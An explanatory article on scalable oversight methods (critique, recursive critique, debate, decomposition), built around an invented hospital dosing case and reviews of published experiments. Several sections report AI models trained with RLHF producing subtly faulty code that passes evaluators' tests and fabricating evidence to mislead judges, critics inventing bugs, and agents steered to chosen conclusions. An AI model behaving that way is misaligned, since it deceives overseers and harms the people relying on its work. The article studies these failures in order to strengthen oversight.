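# Debate and recursive oversight: helping people understand what is wrong with an AI's action, and where that help runs out

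## What a person can and cannot see in an AI's action

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot evaluate well alone. The supervisor is usually a person, and the difficulty is often that the output runs to thousands of pages or requires expertise the person lacks. Most of the methods use other AI systems to help. One system can look for faults in another's work. Two systems can argue opposite sides of a question in front of a person, a procedure called debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. A system can also split a large question into pieces small enough for a person to check, which researchers call decomposition.

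The demand for such methods comes from the way developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process depends on people judging the outputs well. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues warn that people may struggle to judge AI actions efficiently once AI systems match or exceed human ability on a wide range of tasks. Human feedback would then become a poor way to steer those systems.

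### Approving an action and understanding it

A person's approval of an AI's action is weak evidence that they understood it. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps, ask permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

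Anthropic published these numbers to support a decision to replace human approval with the automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. People with something to lose might do better. Still, ordinary users rejected 39% of the plans the agent laid out for them and only 3% of the single commands, so how an action is presented seems to matter a good deal. The volume of material matters too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called often unreliable.

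Careful readers also miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluators who were paid more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, which they could run and test. The study compared outputs from the same model before and after RLHF. Human approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions with one of the reward models, and by 18.3 points on the programs.

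The programming half of the experiment shows how this happens. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. To imitate them, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the model produced partly incorrect programs that were harder to read but still passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading questions, the trained model cherry-picked or fabricated evidence for wrong answers.

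This can happen without any intention to deceive. A correct program earns the reward, and so does a faulty program whose fault the two tests miss. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so when convincing errors are easier to produce than right answers, the model gradually shifts towards producing them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in training by exploiting errors in the reward. The models in the experiment were small by present standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other systems, but the mechanism does not depend on small models or rushed evaluators.

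Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble begins with human approval. The argument has centred on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that raters prefer responses that go along with a user's premise, the reward model learns this preference, and further training amplifies it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this against the successive training stages of three open models. They found that most of the sycophancy was present before any training on preferences. Preference training increased it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

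This is good evidence against human preferences being the main origin of flattery, at least in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It bears less directly on Wen and colleagues' finding. The preference stage in all three models used Direct Preference Optimization or a related method, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, whereas Wen and colleagues had the model generate new outputs and rewarded the ones that scored well. Sycophancy is also only one way of looking good. A program that passes two tests and fails the third can look good without flattering anyone.

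### What better oversight would amount to

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for the safety of highly capable AI, defines a goal that could replace approval, which it calls amplified oversight. The goal is for a person's feedback on an AI output to be as good as it would be if the person "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". The paper gives the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The person can see the move but doesn't know the reasons for it.

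*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also refer to checking a very large number of outputs. The two terms overlap heavily, but scalable oversight covers the whole family of methods, while amplified oversight sets a standard for how good the resulting judgment should be.

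Amplified oversight is a demanding standard, though Shah and colleagues present it as a less ambitious version of informed oversight. Informed oversight would require the overseer to know everything the AI system knew when it produced its outputs, and to endorse them correctly every time. Amplified oversight requires this only for a single input and output. Nobody can observe directly whether a judgment meets the standard, since nobody has unlimited time to reflect, so experimenters mostly use questions with known answers.

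### An invented case

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to analyse 4,000 patient records and recommend a new dosing rule for a drug. The agent writes and runs its own code, then delivers a recommendation with tidy tables. One line of the code excludes 60 patients who stopped treatment because it harmed them. To anyone skimming the code, the line looks like a routine filter that removes incomplete courses of treatment. A doctor has to decide whether the hospital adopts the rule.

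The filter removed sixty patients, or 1.5% of the records. Suppose that 40 of the other 3,940 patients also suffered serious harm but stayed on the drug. In that case, the filter removed more than half of the cases of serious harm. The agent's tables show a rate of about 1.0% (40 in 3,940), while the rate among all the patients is 2.5% (100 in 4,000).

Clinical researchers know this problem. *Planning a clinical research study* observes that the patients with the most serious side effects may well be the ones who depart from a trial's protocol, and recommends including everyone in the analysis. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for the protocols of randomised trials, also warns that leaving out participants who did not adhere can introduce bias. Only part of this guidance applies to hospital records, since they have no randomisation to protect. But the same mechanism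 is at work, because the event that took these patients out of the data is the one the doctor needs to know about.

The story leaves open why the agent wrote the line. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that harm will follow. The doctor would see the same tables either way, but a different half of the amplified standard would expose each problem. If the agent dropped the 60 patients to get a cleaner result, a full view of its reasons would reveal the fault at once. If it reproduced a filter common in other people's code, its reasons would contain nothing alarming, and only reflection on who those patients were would reveal the harm.

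### What an explanation can change

If the agent had recommended a hundred times the usual dose, any doctor would have seen the fault at once and refused. A person only has to pay attention to catch faults like this, but people don't always pay enough attention, as when Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

The exclusion of the 60 patients is clear only after someone explains it. A doctor who cannot read code can then understand that the new rule leaves out patients the drug harmed, and can check their records to confirm it. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case with a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify all of it, but if a second AI system flags a few lines as faulty, a person can quickly judge whether they are.

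Reviewers have reported faults of this sort in actual scientific work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals. One credited an AI reviewer with noticing that a manuscript claimed 1,000 random iterations of a validation procedure while its code ran 68 fixed splits. Finding the discrepancy required reading the code, but a person can confirm it by comparing two numbers. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers reported problems that human reviewers of the same data analyses had not raised, including silently dropped observations, which closely resemble the dosing case, and an algorithm run on simulated data instead of the real data.

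Some faults stay hidden even after every available explanation. The agent might recommend a lower dose for certain patients because of a faint pattern across hundreds of measurements, when the pattern is an accident of this hospital's records. If asked why, its explanation could be little more than that similar patients did worse on the usual dose. Shah and colleagues concede that some reasons for an action may have no short description in words. They hold that good oversight should still take account of those reasons, but they do not claim to know how. A related difficulty is latent knowledge, which is what a model has learned and uses but does not report.

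Some faults in an AI's action are hard to see when a person reviews that action alone. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same datasets and reached diverging conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields read a structured summary of each analysis, and by majority vote found no major methodological error in 31 of 40. The reviewers did not agree closely with one another (a coefficient of 0.30, where 1 would be full agreement). Someone who wants a particular conclusion could therefore steer an agent towards it through choices that are each defensible. An explanation of a single analysis would not reveal the steering, but a reviewer could see it by comparing the analyses or learning what persona the agent had.

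Whether a person can see a fault in an AI's action depends on who they are and what help they have, as well as on the action. A pharmacologist may immediately notice a fault that a hospital manager would need explained, and better systems may one day explain faults that no present system can. Critique, debate and decomposition all aim to help people see faults that are clear once explained. They cannot help with faults that a person still cannot see after every available explanation.

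### Roles and gaps

The judge is the person who gives the verdict, such as the doctor in the dosing case. In many experiments, a weaker AI model stands in for that person. A critic is an AI system that assesses another system's output and identifies what is wrong with it. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before the judge, and each earns its reward by winning.

Experimenters need a baseline for debate, because a judge might improve just from hearing a knowledgeable party talk. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judge could question the consultant, which argued for the true answer in some runs and the false one in others. Consultancy simulates the feedback that ordinary RLHF relies on, because the judge hears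 from the system being judged but from nobody with a reason to contradict it.

These experiments also need a judge who is at a disadvantage, and there are two common ways to arrange this. With an information gap, the debaters see evidence that the judge does not, typically a text they may quote. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same evidence, but the debaters are more skilled than the judge. The doctor faces both. As long as the agent has the code and the doctor has only the tables, there is an information gap, which a critic can close by quoting one line. But a doctor who cannot read code is hardly better off after receiving the code and the 4,000 records. The remaining gap is one of capability, and closing it takes an explanation the doctor can follow.

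Neither hiding a text from the judge nor using a weaker model as judge reproduces the situation that worries researchers most, in which a person oversees a system that is better than people at nearly everything. Shah and colleagues point out that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while future systems may outdo people at reasoning and persuasion too. Using a weaker model as judge captures more of that difference, but the model may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate before people without expertise in the subject and before a range of weaker models, and used general benchmark scores to establish that the debater was more capable than the judges. On that measure, the capability gap was widest for the human judges and the small open models, and narrowest for the commercial models.

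## Asking a second AI to say what is wrong

The shortest procedure for helping a judge has three steps. One AI system proposes an answer or an action. A critic then reads the task and the proposal and writes down what is wrong and where. The judge, who doesn't have to search for problems, goes to that spot, checks whether the objection is true, and decides whether to accept the proposal.

In the dosing case, the hospital would give the critic the agent's code, the 4,000 records and the recommendation. A useful critique would include the line of code that excludes the 60 patients and the fact that the drug had harmed them. The doctor would then open a few of their records to confirm this, ask for the rate of serious harm with everyone included, and reject the rule.

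Asking a second AI for criticism can fail in several ways. The critic may take the filter for a routine one and report no fault, which could leave the doctor more confident. It may object to something harmless, for example by claiming that the code counts some patients twice, and a doctor who can't read code can't easily dismiss the claim. The critic may also be right, but the doctor may not bother to look.

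### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early test of this procedure at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Paid labelers read a summary of one aspect of a text and listed every fault they could find. Some also saw eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Labelers with this help listed about 50% more faults.

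A longer list could mean that people accepted whatever the model suggested. To check, the researchers had some labelers hide a flaw in summaries they wrote and later look for it in other labelers' lists. Those other labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers of the summaries also judged 71% of the faults listed with help to be valid, against 73% of those listed without it, so the extra faults were mostly real. However, the task was fairly easy, and the researchers told labelers to read only as much of the text as they needed. More thorough readers might have gained less.

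Saunders and colleagues also distinguished three abilities that are easy to confuse: producing an answer, recognising a bad one, and explaining what is wrong with it. One of their test tasks was a logic puzzle whose solution must meet every condition on a list. Finding a solution can take a long search, but a critic can explain why a proposed solution fails by naming one condition it breaks, which anyone can check.

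The gap between recognising and explaining a flaw matters most to a judge, who gets little help from a critic that recognises a bad answer but can't explain what is wrong with it. To measure the gap, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question. They then chose the better answer in two ways, first using the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained flaws, and then using people's ratings of how severe the flaws named in its critiques were. On summaries, using the model's own estimate led to better choices, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. The result was the same on the logic puzzle, but the opposite on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

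The summary result suggests that models had latent knowledge of faults that their critiques left out. But Saunders and colleagues note that a model might instead recognise the writing style of a labeler who tends to produce weak summaries, and so predict a poor summary without detecting any particular fault in it.

### Critiques of code and invented faults

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic on a harder task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, with the same kind of reinforcement learning used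 for chatbots. It attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the code, so the reader knows where to look.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made unprompted. CriticGPT also caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but McAleese and colleagues note that the reviewers sometimes didn't know the software library in question and that better ones surely exist.

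CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would work best in training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims. They contributed mainly by deleting comments, and less often added their own.

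In a further test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic claimed to have found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged. The result still shows that a critic can direct a person's attention to flawed answers, although contractors did not confirm a serious problem in about three-quarters of the flagged cases.

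OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company had begun integrating such critics into its contractors' process for rating model outputs. Researchers have since asked whether critiques can help people judge other critiques, and when a critique helps a judge who is weaker than the system being judged.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, another AI system could critique the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating this as often as necessary. To write a first-order critique, a critic compares two answers to a question and then gives an answer of their own. A second-order critic does the same with two first-order critiques, and a third-order critic with two second-order ones. Each critic also sees all the earlier material.

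The proposal depends on each level being easier to judge than the one below. This is plausible when critics disagree about something specific. Suppose one critic tells the doctor that the filter hides harm, and another replies that it removes only incomplete records. The doctor now just has to find out why those 60 patients stopped treatment.

Wen, Lou and colleagues first tested the idea with 32 people judging one another's work on exam questions. On mathematics questions, accuracy was 66% for people answering alone, 83% for first-order critiques, 91% for second-order and 94% for third-order. Accuracy also rose with each order in the other tests, while the time per question mostly stayed the same or fell.

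Much of this rise comes from the extra work at each level. A second-order critique uses two answers and two first-order critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five people answering independently and taking a vote. The researchers compared second-order critiques with two kinds of vote that took similar effort, one among answers and one among first-order critiques. Across five tests, second-order critiques scored 0 to 4 percentage points higher than the better of the two votes. Each test had 64 questions, so even the largest lead was fewer than three questions.

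The results were weaker when people judged AI output, which is the case that matters for oversight. The same participants answered mathematics and English questions using material from a smaller and a larger version of the Qwen2.5 model, making four tests. Reading two of the model's answers raised their accuracy by 9 to 33 points over answering alone. Adding the model's critiques of those answers raised accuracy by another 2 to 8 points in three tests and lowered it by 3 in the other. Adding the model's critiques of its critiques lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points in three tests and raised it by 8 in the other. These differences are small enough that some of the drops may be chance, but the results give little reason to expect that another level of critique makes AI output easier to judge.

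An earlier result from Saunders and colleagues also counts against the premise. Labelers who compared two critiques agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. If critiques were much easier to judge, agreement should have been higher, although it is an indirect measure of difficulty because people can agree on a wrong verdict.

Extra levels also do little about errors that all the critics share. Wen, Lou and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so their tests with people did not cover cases in which every answer is wrong. In their experiments with AI models in all the roles, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had to critique two wrong answers reached the right answer 1.1% of the time, compared with 98.4% when both answers were right. The model is small by current standards, and a stronger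 one might do better. But if two critics both take the filter in the dosing case for routine, their critiques will contain no disagreement about it for anyone to examine.

### When a critique helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on when a single critique helps. A strong AI model proposed an answer, a second copy of the same model criticized it, and a weaker AI model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole answer, so there was a capability gap but no information gap.

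The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A computer can check the answers to both. The researchers call the procedure a debate because the proposer and critic each speak again after the critic's opening statement, but the critic could agree with the proposer. In the baseline, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

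They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it handles right and wrong answers. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that it rejected. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A second F1 score does the same for right answers and the judge's acceptances, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 74 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100. The judge is 74% accurate but has caught no errors. Its F1 score is 0.85 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.43.

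Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on three of the five pairings of debater and judge. It made no measurable difference on the other two, although Elasky and colleagues could not rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, such as working through the code.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
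|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The three pairings that improved did so mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, these endorsements fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts. Judges still rarely rejected correct answers. This pattern is useful for training, because a judge that endorses a wrong answer rewards the model for bad work.

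Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions in these three pairings, with about half as much generated text. More argument from the proposer's side did not provide the same benefit. On the two Qwen pairings, adding a second consultant that defended its own answer did not significantly help the judge, and with the smaller judge it made the verdicts worse.

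#### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when working alone. The judge must also check the critique as a claim rather than summarise it as testimony.

In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, but two of the pairings still did not improve. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, so the judge had little to learn from it. A further experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same 122B model that played the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge did about as well with a critic as the old one had, but much better without one.

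One of the programming problems shows a judge using a critique well. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which a certain total had to equal a given number. The proposer's code rejected only totals below the number of points, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the code. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three points with a total of 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the code.

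In one problem given to the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when its input was 0. The program printed 4, and the right answer was 1. The judge never compared the objection with the code. It wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0 that the code did not contain, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

#### How far the result carries

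Five pairings are a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues describe the two conditions as a hypothesis that their experiments support, not an established law. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and both failed in the other two, so the results cannot show how much each condition matters separately. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. The figures on checking come from an AI model's review of the transcripts, and no person has yet verified that review.

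The size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions. The main prompt told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer. With a simpler prompt, the gain on the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic than it had under the main prompt. The sceptical wording sometimes led the judge to invent a bug in correct code, even when the proposer and critic agreed that the code was correct. The researchers did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those gains might also shrink.

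Most of the critics' mistakes were failures to notice a wrong answer. The critics invented objections to correct answers in less than 2% of their verdicts on the logic puzzles, but in 3% to 11% of their verdicts on code. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, missed a counter update and wrongly reported that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. A trace like this can easily fool a judge who doesn't run the program.

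In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a developer who adopted the critic's verdicts would have done about as well. The judge's checking matters more when the critic has a reason to mislead, as it might after being trained to win, but these experiments did not test that.

### When one critique is enough

One critique is enough when it reduces the decision to something the judge can check, and the judge does check it. In the dosing case, the judge can check the filter once the critic has quoted the line and identified the patients. A judge who can run code can also check a claim that a program fails on a particular input. People may be better able to make such checks than the weaker AI judges in these experiments, since a doctor can open the records or ask a colleague to run the code. But people also skip checks when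 they are busy or trust the system.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommend an audit before anyone relies on a critic for a new kind of task. The audit first compares the critic with the unaided judge on a small set of cases with known answers. If the critic classifies these cases no better, its critiques are unlikely to help. If it does better, the next step is to read a sample of the judge's decisions and see whether the judge checked the objections or only repeated them. For the hospital, this could mean giving doctors some past analyses with known faults and recording whether they open the patient files that the critic points to.

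A critic that finds no fault offers much weaker evidence than one that names a fault the judge can confirm. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases, depending on the pairing. A second critic from a different developer might catch some of what the first one missed, provided the two don't share blind spots.

Some faults also don't fit into one critique. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread over many lines, which can be hard to locate or explain. A critic's objection might also be correct but too difficult for the judge to assess. If the critic told the doctor that the agent's statistical model handles missing measurements wrongly, the doctor would know where the dispute lies but still couldn't settle it. The objection would have to be broken into smaller claims, which decomposition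 and multi-round debates are meant to do.

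## Narrowing a large question to one a person can check

A judge can often split an objection that is too hard to check. The objection about missing measurements might rest on two smaller claims, that the code replaces each missing blood test with the average of the other patients' results and that the patients with missing tests were sicker than the rest. A colleague who reads code can confirm the first. The second may need splitting again, into claims about particular patients. Repeated splitting produces a tree with the original question at the top and leaf claims at the ends, each small enough for the judge to check without further help.

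Debate and decomposition both use such a tree, but debate follows only one path through it. An opponent picks a claim to dispute, the other side splits that claim, and the opponent picks again, until the judge rules on one leaf claim. Decomposition answers every branch and combines the answers on the way back up. Researchers at OpenAI published both ideas in 2018, and they came up with debate while trying to better understand their version of decomposition.

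### The rules of a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, before the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told to choose whichever system "said the most useful true thing". Both systems may defend the same answer in the original game, but experimenters usually assign sides so that one debater has to argue for something false.

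The reward is zero-sum, meaning one system's gain is the other's loss, so each system gains by exposing the other's false statements. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both were honest, but trainers have no independent measure of honesty, so two systems could earn that reward by telling the same consistent lie.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Neither system lists all the merits of either place, and a system that switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through loses, because Bali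 was still a good enough answer to Alaska.

When the material is too large for the judge to read, such as 4,000 patient records, the debaters reveal small parts of it as needed. The trainers can stop holding debates after training, since the system should by then have learned to give answers that would hold up in a debate.

### Halving a long calculation

Narrowing is easiest to follow in a calculation where each step uses only the previous step's result. Suppose one AI system, the defender, reports the result of a 1,024-step calculation, and a second system, the challenger, claims the result is wrong. The judge can check any single step but doesn't have time to check them all.

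The defender must first state the intermediate result after step 512. If that result is wrong, the first half contains an error. If it is right, the error must be in the second half, because the final result is wrong. The challenger picks the half it disputes, the defender states the result in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. In the table, the defender's results are right up to step 699 and wrong from step 700 on.

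| Round | Result the defender states | Right or wrong | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after step 512 | right | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | after step 768 | wrong | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | after step 640 | right | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | after step 704 | wrong | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | after step 672 | right | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | after step 688 | right | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | after step 696 | right | 697 to 704 |
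| 8 | after step 700 | wrong | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | after step 698 | right | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | after step 699 | right | 700 only |

Both sides now accept the result after step 699. The judge carries out step 700, compares the outcome with what the defender stated, and rules against the defender.

Stating different intermediate results would only have moved the faulty step. The defender starts from a result everyone accepts and has to end at a false one, so one half or the other always contains a false step. If the original result is right, an honest defender states only true intermediate results, and the challenger ends up disputing a step that the judge finds correct.

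Each extra round doubles the length of calculation the judge can handle. Twenty rounds are enough for 1,048,576 steps.

### Down to one excluded patient

Debaters can narrow a question about a count in the same way. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some large number. The defender states a total for each half of the range, and the challenger picks a half whose total is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime.

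The dosing case is also a dispute about a count. The agent claims that the drug seriously harms about 1.0% of patients. When the challenger presses it, the agent splits this claim into two parts. The first is that 40 of the 3,940 patients in its tables suffered serious harm, and the second is that the 60 patients its code left out would not change the rate. The challenger accepts the first part and disputes the second.

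If the agent says that none of the 60 patients stopped treatment because the drug harmed them, the challenger only has to name one who did. The doctor opens that patient's record and reads why treatment stopped, and the agent loses.

A more careful agent might say that the drug harmed two of the 60. A single record no longer refutes this claim, so the challenger asks the agent to divide its two cases between the first 30 names on the list and the last 30. The true figure is 30 in each half, so at least one of the agent's figures must be too low. The challenger picks a half with too low a figure and repeats the process, which shrinks the disputed group from 60 patients to 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. After six rounds the two sides disagree about whether the drug harmed one patient, so the doctor needs to open only one of the 4,000 records.

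That record shows only that the agent's count was wrong somewhere, not that the true rate is 2.5%. An agent that missed one case would lose in the same way as one that missed 58. To establish the challenger's figure of 60, the two sides would have to swap roles, with the challenger defending its count. An honest agent can protect itself by claiming only what its argument needs, for instance that the drug harmed at most five of the 60. For uncertain evidence, Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

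### Why a false claim should lose

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, where a "lie" is any defence of a false claim, deliberate or not. A debater defending a false claim has to support it with further claims, and at least one of those must also be false, or the original would be true. The challenger picks that one and the defender has to support it in turn, so the false claims get smaller until the judge can recognise one. A single fault anywhere in this support is enough to refute the defender.

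If this works, a lying debater loses to a competent opponent, and training that rewards winning makes true answers more common. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone. They stress that only experiments can show whether lying is harder in a given setting, because the argument makes several assumptions that can fail.

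Narrowing a question through debate assumes that every false claim has a false part for the challenger to pick. This is always true of a false calculation or count, but may not be true of a false conclusion drawn from a hundred weak hints. A debater could report every hint accurately and still weigh them badly. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the pieces of evidence can simply be added together, but are unsure whether it works in general.

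The challenger also has to find the false part, so the two debaters should be about equally capable. Trainers can arrange this by having copies of one model play both sides. Equal skill doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which no participant can find the faulty step.

The judge then has to rule correctly on the leaf claim and accept that one refuted point decides the debate. People may find that rule unnatural. If a debater makes one moving argument and one misleading argument, a judge may still believe the moving one after seeing the misleading one exposed. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

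The evidence at the end must be genuine. Irving and colleagues observe that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. The doctor should therefore open the patient's record in the hospital's own system, because the agent could have altered any copy it supplies.

Debaters must also be unable to change their earlier claims. A defender that could revise its midpoint after hearing the objection would never lose the halving game. The challenger needs a similar restriction, or it could reject one correct step after another until the judge gave up. In Irving and colleagues' example of a proof thousands of pages long, the challenger names the first mistake, which commits it to accepting everything before that point.

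Finally, the argument is about perfect players, and training may not produce them. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees it will. They describe a possible cycle in which both systems become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and are then beaten by a system that starts lying again.

### What a judge with little time can decide

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

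Without any help, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system gives the judge a proof to check alone, the judge can handle the larger class NP, which contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One of these problems is whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed one is quick.

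For some questions, nobody knows of a short proof. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Showing a strong opening move proves little, because a full proof would need a reply to every move the opponent could make, another reply to every possible move after that, and so on, which would make it far too long to read. In a debate, two perfect players play the game while the judge checks that their moves are legal and counts the score. If the first player can force a win, it will win this game.

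The difference can be written as a formula. Let H(q, x) = 1 mean that the judge accepts the answer to question q after reading the proof x. Checking a proof alone settles questions of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

A debate with one statement from each side settles questions of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where x is the first debater's statement and y is the opponent's reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". Irving and colleagues show that debates with a polynomial number of statements can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

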